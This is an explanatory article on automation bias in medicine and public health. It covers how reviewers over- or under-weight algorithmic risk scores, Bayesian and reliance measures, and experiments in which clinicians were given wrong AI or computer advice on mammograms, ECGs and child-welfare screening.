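# Automation bias in medicine and public health: when human reviewers defer to algorithmic risk scores

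## Risk scores, the people who review them and how deference is measured

Automation bias is the tendency of people to follow automated advice when other evidence should have outweighed it. In medicine and public health, the advice is often a risk score, a number or category computed from data about a case to estimate the chance of a particular outcome, such as a cancer on a scan or a child's removal from home. Hospitals and public agencies usually leave the decision to a reviewer, meaning the physician, nurse, radiologist, hotline worker or claims reviewer who sees the score and then makes or approves the decision. These institutions expect the reviewer to follow good scores and catch bad ones. Reviewers sometimes follow wrong scores and sometimes discount right ones, and the frequency of both errors is harder to measure than it looks.

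### The forms a score takes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives several clinical examples in its January 2026 guidance on decision-support software. One program predicts a patient's risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. Another estimates the risk of death and complications within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant, so that doctor and patient can plan before the operation.

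Since August 2016, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a score from 1 to 20. The county's page on the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will come to harm within two years. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), in the tool's early years two statistical models used administrative records (demographics, past welfare contact, criminal justice and behavioural health data) to estimate, for every child on the report, the probability of removal from home and the probability of another call to the hotline. The program sorted each probability into one of twenty ranked groups and showed the worker the highest group number that any child received from either model. A score of 20 therefore meant that at least one child ranked in roughly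 the top twentieth for one of the two outcomes, not that the child had a 20% chance of it. If a child's removal score reached 18, the screen also showed the label "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

Other systems present their estimates as a percentage, a colour, an alert that interrupts the reviewer's work, or an outlined region on an X-ray. Most of these forms discard information. If a hospital sets an alert to fire when a patient's risk of sepsis reaches 10%, patients at 11% and 80% set off the same alert, and a patient at 9% sets off none. The alert also contains a recommendation, because somebody chose 10% as the point at which a nurse should act, whereas a probability alone leaves that choice to the reviewer.

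### Two kinds of error and their opposite

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. Airlines automated navigation, fuel planning and fault detection largely to reduce human error, but psychologists working with NASA found that the automation created a new kind of error. In Mosier and colleagues' definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished omission errors from commission errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a nurse who waits for a sepsis alert overlooks a patient whose 9% risk score did not trigger it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong score or recommendation. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites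 a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need.

Medicine adopted the concept almost unchanged. By 2012 there were enough experiments for Goddard and colleagues to pool some of them into a single estimate, and the FDA's guidance uses the same two categories of error, omission and commission. The guidance cites a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference to support its statement that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user has no time to consider other information. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experimental work and concluded that imperfect decision aids produce both kinds of error. It also found that complacency, a related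 failure to monitor automation when other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices and does not go away with simple practice.

Under-reliance, the opposite fault, means giving a score less weight than its accuracy warrants. Some researchers call it algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe experiments in which people preferred human judgement despite clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. Romeo and Conti (2025) review 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. They treat the two faults as opposite forms of miscalibrated trust and concede that nobody fully understands why both are so common. Appropriate reliance is usually defined as following the score when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

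That definition is easier to apply to some scores than to others. A biopsy can settle whether software was right to mark a tumour, but a 30% estimate of heart attack risk may have been sound even if the patient never has one. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, where the truth can be known at the time, from prognostic ones, where some uncertainty is unavoidable. A prognostic score may be called "wrong" because the outcome went against the recommendation or because the program computed the score from faulty data, which are different failings. A reviewer may also have good reason to decide against an accurate score. For example, a hotline worker who knows that investigators recently visited the family can accept that the risk is high and still see no use in another visit.

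### Why agreement does not show deference

Deference, unlike automation bias, is a neutral term. A reviewer defers when their decision moves towards the score because they have seen it, whether the score is right or wrong. If a radiologist spots an obvious tumour, notices that the software has outlined it too and recalls the patient, they have agreed with the software but not deferred to it.

Agencies tend to report how often staff agree with the tool, because their records contain that information. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives a concurrence rate of 61% for referrals that the tool marked for automatic screen-in between December 2016 and November 2018. If staff would have sent 61% of those families for investigation without the flag, it may have changed nothing. If they would have sent 40%, the flag raised the share by 21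 percentage points. The published rate is not enough to tell which of these happened, or whether staff were right to close the other 39%.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the point into their definition. They define a person's reliance level as

Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own recommendation),

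that is, the probability of going with the AI in those cases where the two differ. Where they coincide, the level has no meaning. Research practice is looser. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight reported how often people agreed with the advice and eight how often people switched their answer after seeing it. Neither fraction shows whether the people were right to do so.

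### Three designs that separate the two

The most direct way to learn what reviewers would have decided alone is to ask them before they see the score, then let them revise. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did this. The method records each change of mind, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* to build a measure with two parts. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they began wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they began right and the advice was wrong. Someone who always accepts the advice scores 100% on the first and zero on the second.

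Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the score may change what they do next. A doctor who has just written down a diagnosis may defend it, or may have thought harder than a busy ward allows. Many systems in use instead show the score from the start. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used lay people, so their figures are a weak guide to how nurses and radiologists behave.

A randomised comparison avoids the first of these problems. Researchers show the score to one randomly assigned group and withhold it from another, so the groups are alike on average. However, they cannot tell which particular decisions the score changed.

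Researchers can also study errors that they have planted or that later came to light. Planting errors guarantees enough wrong advice to measure its effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The experimenters chose this 30% error rate, so the effect on overall accuracy in such a study does not carry over to a hospital. Working systems also occasionally produce errors. Allegheny County discovered after launch that a software fault had fed incorrect inputs to its models, which allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to recalculate the scores workers should have seen and compare them with the scores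 they were shown.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka planted errors in a monitoring aid and compared students who used it with students who had no aid. Eighty undergraduates performed a simulated flying task, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. The aid announced events and recommended responses. Of 100 events, it missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the gauges and map were always accurate and that the aid was not.

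Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18, so inattention alone cannot explain the gap. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though instruments they knew to be correct contradicted them. Some of these errors may have been ordinary slips, and the other group had no instructions to follow, so there is no direct comparison. But students without the aid got only about 18% of the 88 routine events wrong, compared with the 65% error rate on the wrong instructions.

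The aid still improved overall performance. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students with the aid averaged 83.03 correct responses, compared with 71.85 for students without it. Over all 100 events, the averages were 88.67 and 83.68. Students with the aid underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was actually 94%, which suggests that people's stated trust in a system may be a poor measure of how far they defer to it.

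### A worked example

Risk scores can bring the same mix of gain and harm. For example, a score might indicate the right answer in 900 of 1,000 cases that each need a yes-or-no decision.

| | Cases | Right without the score | Right with the score | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score right | 900 | 720 | 855 | 45 |
| Score wrong | 100 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 800 | 905 | 95 |

With the score, the reviewer's accuracy rises from 80% to 90.5%. But among the 100 cases with a wrong score, the reviewer gets only 50 right, down from 80 when working alone. The reviewer overrides 9.5% of the scores, and 50 of those 95 overrides are correct.

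A before-and-after design would show what lies behind these totals. Assume that seeing the score never drives the reviewer away from an answer they already shared. The reviewer and the score then disagree at first in 260 cases, which fall into the four outcomes that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists for such disagreements:

| Reviewer's first view | Score | Final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
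| Wrong | Right | Switches and is right | 135 |
| Wrong | Right | Stays and is wrong | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | Stays and is right | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches and is wrong | 30 |

Relative AI reliance is 135 out of 180, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. The reviewer makes 45 errors by discounting correct scores and 30 by following wrong ones.

None of this is visible in the override rate, which is often the only figure available from a hospital's records. A second reviewer could also override 95 scores but be correct in only five of them, and would then have an accuracy of 81.5%. A third could be correct in 80 of 95 and reach 96.5%. A fourth might never look at the scores and still be right in 855 of the first group of cases and 50 of the second. That reviewer's override rate would also be 9.5%, without any deference to the scores.

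How we judge the original reviewer depends on the comparison. With the score, the reviewer makes 105 more right decisions than when working alone, but only five more than a hospital that followed the score automatically and was right 900 times. Those five are the 50 correct overrides minus the 45 mistaken ones.

Guo and colleagues separate how often a person follows advice from how well the person chooses when to follow it. Suppose, generously, that the evidence in each case were enough to show whether the reviewer or the score was right. An ideal reviewer would then follow the score in 180 of the 260 disagreements and be right in 980 cases overall, failing only in the 20 where both were wrong. The actual reviewer follows it in 165. A reviewer who followed it equally often but in the best cases would be right in 965. The actual reviewer makes 75 fewer right decisions than the ideal one, 15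 from following the score too seldom and 60 from following it in the wrong cases, so urging this reviewer to trust the score more or less would leave most of the loss in place.

Real evidence is seldom that clear, and Guo and colleagues set their benchmark at what a rational person could achieve with the information available. They also weigh errors by their consequences instead of counting them all equally. In a screening clinic, if the 30 new errors are missed cancers and the 135 corrections spared healthy women a second appointment, the score may do more harm than good even though it raises accuracy by 10.5 percentage points.

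## How a reviewer should weigh a score, and why reviewers may weigh it wrongly

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, sets a benchmark for how far a score ought to move a reviewer. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. In this form the rule is a multiplication:

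odds after seeing the score = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio of the score

The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more probable the score is if the patient has the condition than if the patient does not. Suppose a radiologist reads a chest X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 10%. Software then gives the film a score that is nine times as common among patients with pneumonia as among patients without it. The odds of pneumonia rise from 1/9 to 1/9 × 9 = 1, so the radiologist should now put the chance at 50%.

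Screens rarely show likelihood ratios, so the reviewer has to compare the displayed probability with the base rate, the share of all such patients who have the condition, to work out how strong the software's evidence is. If 5% of patients sent for this X-ray have pneumonia, the odds before anyone looks at the film are 1 to 19. A likelihood ratio of 9 turns them into 9 to 19, so the software would display 32%. The radiologist's own reading was 10%, and the right answer, 50%, is higher than both because both are above the base rate. If the radiologist and the software each found a separate reason for suspicion, the two reasons together count for more than either alone.

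### When the score repeats what the reviewer already knows

The radiologist and the algorithm may well have relied on the same evidence, since both used the same film. If one faint shadow raised both estimates, the score partly repeats evidence that the radiologist has already counted. The likelihood ratio in the formula should therefore be conditional. Among patients whose films would lead this radiologist to estimate a 10% chance of pneumonia, it is how many times more common the score is in those with pneumonia than in those without. If that ratio is 3 instead of 9, the odds rise from 1/9 to 3/9, and the radiologist should raise the estimate only to 25%.

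Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, describe departures from this benchmark with a formula that they adapt from the economist David Grether:

log(odds after) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the score) + d × log(reviewer's own odds)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, in which b is the weight on the score and d is the weight on the reviewer's own view. A reviewer who follows Bayes' rule has b = d = 1 and uses the conditional likelihood ratio. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as over-weighting the score (b greater than d) and automation neglect as under-weighting it (b less than d). They treat ignoring the overlap as a separate mistake, in which the reviewer uses the likelihood ratio of the score alone. Their definition of automation bias is narrower than the usual one because it concerns only the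 weights. A reviewer who counts the same shadow twice can therefore follow a wrong score against better evidence without showing automation bias as they define it.

If reviewers give their own view its full weight (d = 1), the formula reduces to own odds × (likelihood ratio)^b. For the patient at 10%, and a score whose likelihood ratio taken alone is 9, it gives these estimates:

| What the score adds to the radiologist's reading | Correct estimate | Ignores overlap, full weight | Ignores overlap, half weight (b = 0.5) |
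|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 9 (no overlap) | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Factor of 3 (partial overlap) | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Factor of 1 (nothing new) | 10% | 50% | 25% |

When overlap is partial, a reviewer who ignores it but gives the score half weight multiplies the odds by the square root of 9, which is 3, and reaches the correct 25% because the two mistakes cancel. The same habit makes the estimate too low when there is no overlap and too high when the score adds nothing. Overlap varies from patient to patient, so no single discount works for all of them. Overlap also makes the mistakes hard to tell apart, because a reviewer who allows for partial overlap but gives the score double weight multiplies the odds by 3² = 9 and reaches 50%, the same estimate as a reviewer who ignores the overlap and gives the score full weight.

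Giving a score less weight sometimes doesn't help, because the overlap between the score and the reviewer's own evidence can reverse what the score means. Suppose a radiologist sees a dense patch and puts the chance of pneumonia at 60%, while the software shows 20%. If the base rate is 5%, a score of 20% taken alone is evidence for pneumonia, with a likelihood ratio of 4.75. But when a film looks this suspicious and the patient does have pneumonia, the software usually shows much more than 20%, so the low score should reduce the radiologist's estimate. If the likelihood ratio given what the radiologist has already seen is 0.5, the estimate should fall from 60% to 43%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap would instead raise it to 88%, or to 77% by giving the score half weight, and both are further from 43% than the original 60%.

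Such reversals, in which the conditional and stand-alone likelihood ratios point in opposite directions, occurred 22.5% of the time in the radiologists' assessments that Agarwal and colleagues analysed. In the model that fitted those radiologists best, they neglected the overlap and used weights of b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. Under that model, the estimate for the patient in the table would rise from 10% to about 20%.

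*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) identifies two losses when the AI and the person rely on some of the same evidence. The AI has less to add, and a person who ignores the overlap counts the shared evidence twice. Both losses disappear when the two sources are independent. In a related model from Bennouna's *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a more capable AI can make a person who ignores the overlap less accurate, because the evidence they double-count is stronger. Low trust in the AI can offset this error, so efforts to raise trust might do harm.

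Bennouna separates the two mistakes by pairing the same workers with different AI systems. On ChatBench, a data set of people answering test questions with a chatbot's help, workers weighted the AI's information at about a quarter of what it deserved. Correcting their trust would have raised accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points with the stronger chatbot, GPT-4o, and by almost nothing with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The workers were not clinicians, and a chat leaves more room for persuasion than a risk score does.

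### From an estimate to a decision

Two reviewers who agree on a probability may still disagree about what to do, because they judge the possible mistakes differently. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a reviewer acts when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, which is the median ratio implied by the radiologists' choices, the reviewer should act at odds above 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. If a miss is twenty times as bad, the threshold falls to odds of 1 to 20, just under 5%.

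Psychologists who study signal detection measure a person's ability to tell cases apart separately from their inclination to act. Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, give the example of three social workers who reach the same assessment of a child's risk. One refers the child, another repeats the assessment and the third dismisses the case. The inclination to act seems to be a fairly stable trait. A group of 165 British general practitioners (GPs) judged fictional patients with one type of possible cancer and, about a year later, with another. GPs who referred readily for one type tended to do so for the other, but those who were better at telling cases apart for one type did not tend to be better for the other.

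In their new experiment, Kostopoulou and colleagues asked 200 GPs whether they would urgently refer nine invented patients with possible bowel cancer, then showed them an algorithm's risk estimate and let them revise their answers. Afterwards the GPs rated how serious each kind of mistake was from 0 to 100. The median GP rated missing a cancer 65 points worse than referring someone unnecessarily. GPs with a larger gap were more likely to refer, but the effect was modest. A gap of 65 points corresponds to about a quarter of a step on the five-step scale from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely" to refer. The researchers found no significant sign that the algorithm weakened this effect.

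The median GP would also accept referring 33 people without cancer to find one person with it. Applied to a single patient, that ratio implies referring at a risk of 1 in 34, or 2.9%, almost exactly the 3% in national guidance. But the GPs' answers did not predict which patients they referred. Kostopoulou and colleagues suspect that doctors rely on rough categories and maxims such as "better safe than sorry" rather than calculating.

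A reviewer can reasonably defer to software more in one direction than the other when one kind of error does more harm. Suppose software flags patients whose risk is above 10%, and a GP thinks referral worthwhile above 3%. The GP should refer almost every flagged patient and many unflagged ones. The clinic's records will make the GP appear to trust the software when it flags a patient and distrust it when it doesn't, even if the GP weighs every estimate correctly. A nurse for whom each false alarm takes time from other patients may have good reason to override more flags and accept the software's judgment when it doesn't flag a patient. If either of them is mistaken, the mistake may be about the value of early treatment or the burden of unnecessary tests, which better software would not correct.

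### Why a score should not do harm on average

A reviewer who weighs a score correctly can expect to decide at least as well with it as without it, because they can always ignore it. They change their decision only if the evidence, including the score, favors another one. Some patients will still fare worse as a result, but across many patients the gains will at least match the losses.

Suppose a radiologist puts each of 1,000 patients at a 10% risk of pneumonia, and 100 of them have it. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the radiologist should follow up only patients whose risk is above 33%. Without a score, the radiologist therefore follows up none of them and misses all 100 cases. Software then marks 60 of the ill patients and 180 of the healthy ones as high risk. The mark is three times as common among the ill (60% against 20%), so a marked patient's risk is 25%. That is still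 below 33%, so a radiologist who updates correctly still follows up nobody and does no worse than without the score.

A radiologist who ignores the overlap and multiplies by 9 believes the risk is 50% and follows up all 240 marked patients. This leaves 40 misses and creates 180 false alarms, which count as much as 90 misses, so the total harm rises from the equivalent of 100 misses to 130. Using the software therefore makes the outcome worse, even though its marks contain real information. If it had marked only 60 healthy patients, the factor of 9 would have been right, and following up the 120 marked patients would have reduced the total to 70.

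Agarwal and colleagues prove that under-weighting a score cannot by itself make reviewers do worse on average than they would without it. If reviewers allow for the overlap between the score and their own information, and give their own view full weight, an under-weighted score moves them in the right direction but not far enough. Whenever it moves them across the threshold for action, the correct estimate would have crossed it too. Over-weighting the score can move reviewers across the threshold when the evidence does not justify it, and so can ignoring the overlap, at any weight above zero.

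Doing worse with a score than without it is a sign that the reviewer misused it, but the reviewer's reasoning may not be at fault. A reviewer who is wrong about the software's accuracy can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still do worse. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether faulty reasoning or a mistaken belief about accuracy explains the behaviour they observed. The proof also assumes that the reviewer has the same private evidence in both cases, as if they examined the film equally carefully with and without the score.

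### Attention, anchoring and the loss of trust

Reviewers who have a score may look less carefully at the other evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* proposed a single model, centred on attention, for complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately. On this account, the problem starts before any weighing, because the reviewer may never gather the evidence that ought to outweigh a wrong score. The model predicts more errors among busy reviewers and few commission errors among those who really examine the contrary evidence. Better information on the screen would help only if reviewers looked at it, which eye-tracking can help to establish.

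Checking less is sometimes reasonable. If a score is wrong once in 1,000 cases and each check takes five minutes, a nurse who checks every case spends about 83 hours for each error they could catch. That would be a poor use of their time if the error delayed a routine appointment, but perhaps a good one if it led to a death.

Anchoring is a different mechanism. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number can pull people's later estimates towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested for this effect by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's figure had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own earlier estimate, and its influence grew under time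 pressure.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, but an expert who updated sensibly would also move towards a useful estimate. A sharper test would use a number that the reviewer knows to be uninformative, or vary whether the number appears before or after the reviewer makes a judgement. If reviewers anchor, a score shown first should pull their judgement towards it, while those who judge before seeing the score should stay too close to their own estimate. Anchoring could therefore cause over-reliance in a clinic that shows the score first and under-reliance in one that shows it later.

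Other psychologists think of people as averaging their own view with the advice. They measure the result as the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A radiologist who first estimates a risk of 10%, sees a score of 32% and settles on 21% has moved halfway to the score, giving it a weight of 0.5. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, review earlier experiments in which the average weight was usually lower, often between 0.2 and 0.3 for advice from other people. They list three possible reasons: people anchor on their first answer, they know their own reasons but not the adviser's, and they are overconfident. Equal averaging is the best policy if the adviser is drawn at random from the same population as the person advised, which is not the case for a risk score trained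 on millions of records.

In Pálfi and colleagues' experiment, 157 GPs estimated the risk of bowel cancer from 20 written descriptions of invented patients, then saw the figure from QCancer, a risk calculator available to British GPs, and could revise their estimates. The mean weight they gave the calculator's figure was 0.54, where 0 means keeping the original estimate and 1 means adopting the calculator's. Few responses were close to an even average of the two, with only 12% of the weights between 0.4 and 0.6. The GPs kept their original estimate in 29% of responses and adopted the calculator's figure in 27%. Giving them a short explanation of how the calculator was developed and tested made no significant difference.

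Pálfi and colleagues regard the result as encouraging, but it is less so by the Bayesian benchmark. The clinical details in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* were limited to factors that QCancer can use, so the GPs had no contextual information of their own to add. If the calculator was accurate, the right weight was close to 1, and the GPs' average of 0.54 was too low. The right weight could be quite different with a real patient, who might look ill or mention something the calculator does not include.

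Researchers commonly cap the measure at 1, assuming that nobody should go beyond the advice, but Bayes' rule has no such limit. In the opening example, with no overlap, the correct move from 10% to 50% after a score of 32% gives a weight of 1.8. The formula is also undefined when the reviewer's first estimate equals the score, which happened in 7% of the GPs' responses.

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey used the term "algorithm aversion" for the loss of trust after people see an algorithm make a mistake. People can lose trust in this way without generally preferring human advice. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, clinicians gave an average weight of 0.44 to a prognostic algorithm and 0.31 to another clinician. If the aversion account is right, the weight a reviewer gives an algorithm will depend on what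 the reviewer has recently seen, and will drop after a visible error by more than the error justifies.

A reviewer should trust a program somewhat less after seeing it make a mistake, but how much less depends on how many cases the reviewer has seen. After 90 right answers in 100 cases, one failure should lower the reviewer's estimate of the program's accuracy only from 90% to about 89%. After nine right answers in ten, it should lower the estimate to about 82%, so a newcomer has more reason to lose confidence sharply than a colleague with years of experience. Reviewers also recognize false alarms more easily than successes. A nurse who answers a false alarm for sepsis finds a well patient at once, but if the alarm is right and early treatment works, the patient may also look well, and the nurse can mistake the success for another false alarm.

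## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

A reviewer who gives a score too much weight, or who counts shared evidence twice, will sometimes change a correct answer to a wrong one. Hospitals rarely record what a clinician would have decided alone, so researchers study these reversals by showing clinicians computer advice that the researchers know is wrong.

### The early experiments and the 26% figure

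Goddard and colleagues estimated in a 2012 review that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, and papers on automation bias in medicine still quote that figure. Goddard describes the work behind it in a doctoral thesis. A search of five databases found 13,821 papers. Of these, 74 met the criteria, but only four were good enough and similar enough to pool. Hillson (1995), Tsai (2003) and Southern (2009) gave clinicians electrocardiograms, tracings of the heart's electrical activity, either alone or with a mistaken computer interpretation. In the fourth study, Sowan (2006) asked nurses to find errors in children's drug infusions by checking them against computer-generated or handwritten orders.

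| Experiment | Wrong decisions with the computer output | Wrong decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hillson | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Tsai | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Southern | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| Sowan | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| Total | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) |

After weighting, the risk of a wrong decision was 1.26 times as high with the computer output (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). Clinicians who never saw the output made the wrong decision 42% of the time, and seeing it added about 12 wrong decisions per 100.

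The added mistakes could have affected treatment. In Southern's experiment, 17 of the 56 junior doctors who saw the wrong interpretation recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of the 49 who did not see it.

The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats all 834 decisions as independent even though 360 of them came from Tsai's 30 physicians. Sowan's experiment is also hard to compare with the others, because it tested two formats for an order rather than advice against no advice. But it carries only about an eighth of the weight, and the three electrocardiogram studies all found effects in the same direction.

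Goddard considers the rate of "negative consultations" a clearer measure. In a negative consultation, a clinician has the right answer, consults the system and changes to a wrong one. Four other studies, in which clinicians used diagnostic programs or electronic reference sources, reported this in 6% to 11% of cases. Those percentages look small partly because they include cases in which the clinician's first answer was already wrong. In a 2005 study by Westbrook, 29% of answers were right before clinicians used the system, and 7% of all answers went from right to wrong, so clinicians lost about a quarter of their initial right answers. They also corrected about 28% of all answers and finished with 50% right, so the system helped them considerably overall.

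### Mammograms with planted errors

More recent experiments use image-reading software instead of the line or two of text that electrocardiogram machines offered in the 1990s. The best known is reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 40 test mammograms, 12 of which came with wrong suggestions. The radiologists rated each mammogram using the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), whose categories range from a normal finding to one that strongly suggests cancer.

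| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestion was right and differed mainly when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that put the mammogram in too high a category. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of how much such suggestions swayed a reader, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

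All three groups also gave a wrong rating to about a fifth of the mammograms for which they had a correct suggestion. Based on the percentages in the table, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of the 40 test mammograms correctly, and the very experienced rated about 71% correctly. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced radiologists scored lower than that because they rejected some correct suggestions and accepted most of the wrong ones.

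The damage done by the wrong suggestions is harder to measure. Every radiologist saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so nobody knows how they would have rated those 12 without one. If the 12 were difficult to read, some of the gap would have appeared anyway. A wrong category also doesn't always change a woman's care. Categories 1 and 2, for example, both mean the radiologist sees no sign of cancer, and both lead to routine screening.

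A smaller experiment by Pesapane and colleagues did include unaided reading. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone and, at least a month later, with recommendations from an AI. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the recommendations by one category, making them wrong but plausible. Radiologists followed the altered recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it before giving their own answer. When they answered first, the altered recommendation led to a biased revision in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Heatmaps showing which part of the image the recommendation was based on roughly halved both rates.

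The 36.1% figure is much lower than the share of wrong ratings in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, but it covers only readings in which the radiologist followed the altered recommendation. Dratsch and colleagues counted every incorrect rating, whatever its cause.

### Cancers the software misses and alarms it should not have raised

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by University of Nottingham researchers that used real errors made by a commercial program, Lunit. The journal *Radiology* published the full study in July 2026. Ten readers from England's breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, assessed the same 60 with the program's help. The program outlined any region that it scored at 10 or more on a scale of suspicion from 0 to 100. It had missed the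 cancer in 14 of the mammograms, outlined something harmless in another 14, and handled the remaining 32 correctly.

On the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% when they used the program, or from ten cancers to five or six. These were omission errors by specialists who had already shown that they could find most of the tumours.

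The program's false alarms had the opposite effect. Median specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39% on the 14 mammograms with false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they worked alone. Only two did so after the program outlined three regions on it.

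The scores on the outlines may explain the odd finding that a false alarm made readers less likely to raise one themselves. In that example, the program gave its three regions scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The researchers counted this as a false alarm because the scores reached the display threshold, but a radiologist who was already worried about the same spot could take a score of 35 as reassurance and be using it well.

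Another possibility is that the readers recalled fewer women overall in the second round. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if no prompt misled anyone. Everyone read without the program first, and no group read twice without it, so the design cannot separate the effect of the program from the effect of a second reading. A Swedish experiment, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found the same combination across its whole set of mammograms. With AI support, sensitivity fell by 7%, specificity rose by 28% and reading time fell by 38%.

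Eye-tracking gives some evidence against a general change in the second round. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the Nottingham researchers as saying that the readers' gaze changed only on mammograms where the program was wrong. On cancers the program missed, readers paused their gaze 0.44 times per second, down from 0.47 without the program. On false alarms, the average pause shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. The researchers interpret the first result as reduced search. But the rate of pauses fell by only 6%, while readers missed nearly half the cancers they had caught alone. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the program had not marked it. Better scanning habits would not prevent that error, since it comes from judgment rather than attention.

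Other experiments found that false alarms do mislead readers. *The message matters* reviews earlier research on computer-aided detection, an older type of image-marking software. In that research, readers missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them than when they had no software, and false marks led them to recall more healthy women.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* suggests that experience explains part of the disagreement. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without an AI's findings. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only seven when the AI raised a false alarm. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, while very experienced readers stayed at 19. The Nottingham readers resembled this last group and also resisted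 false alarms.

Goddard's review gives another reason. Its studies of computer-aided detection had mixed results, and some found no automation bias even though readers could have shown it. Moberg, one of the researchers, explained in 2001 that the software generally made false marks on different features from those that fooled people, so readers could easily dismiss them. This can't explain the Nottingham result, because those readers wrongly recalled most of the same healthy women when they worked alone.

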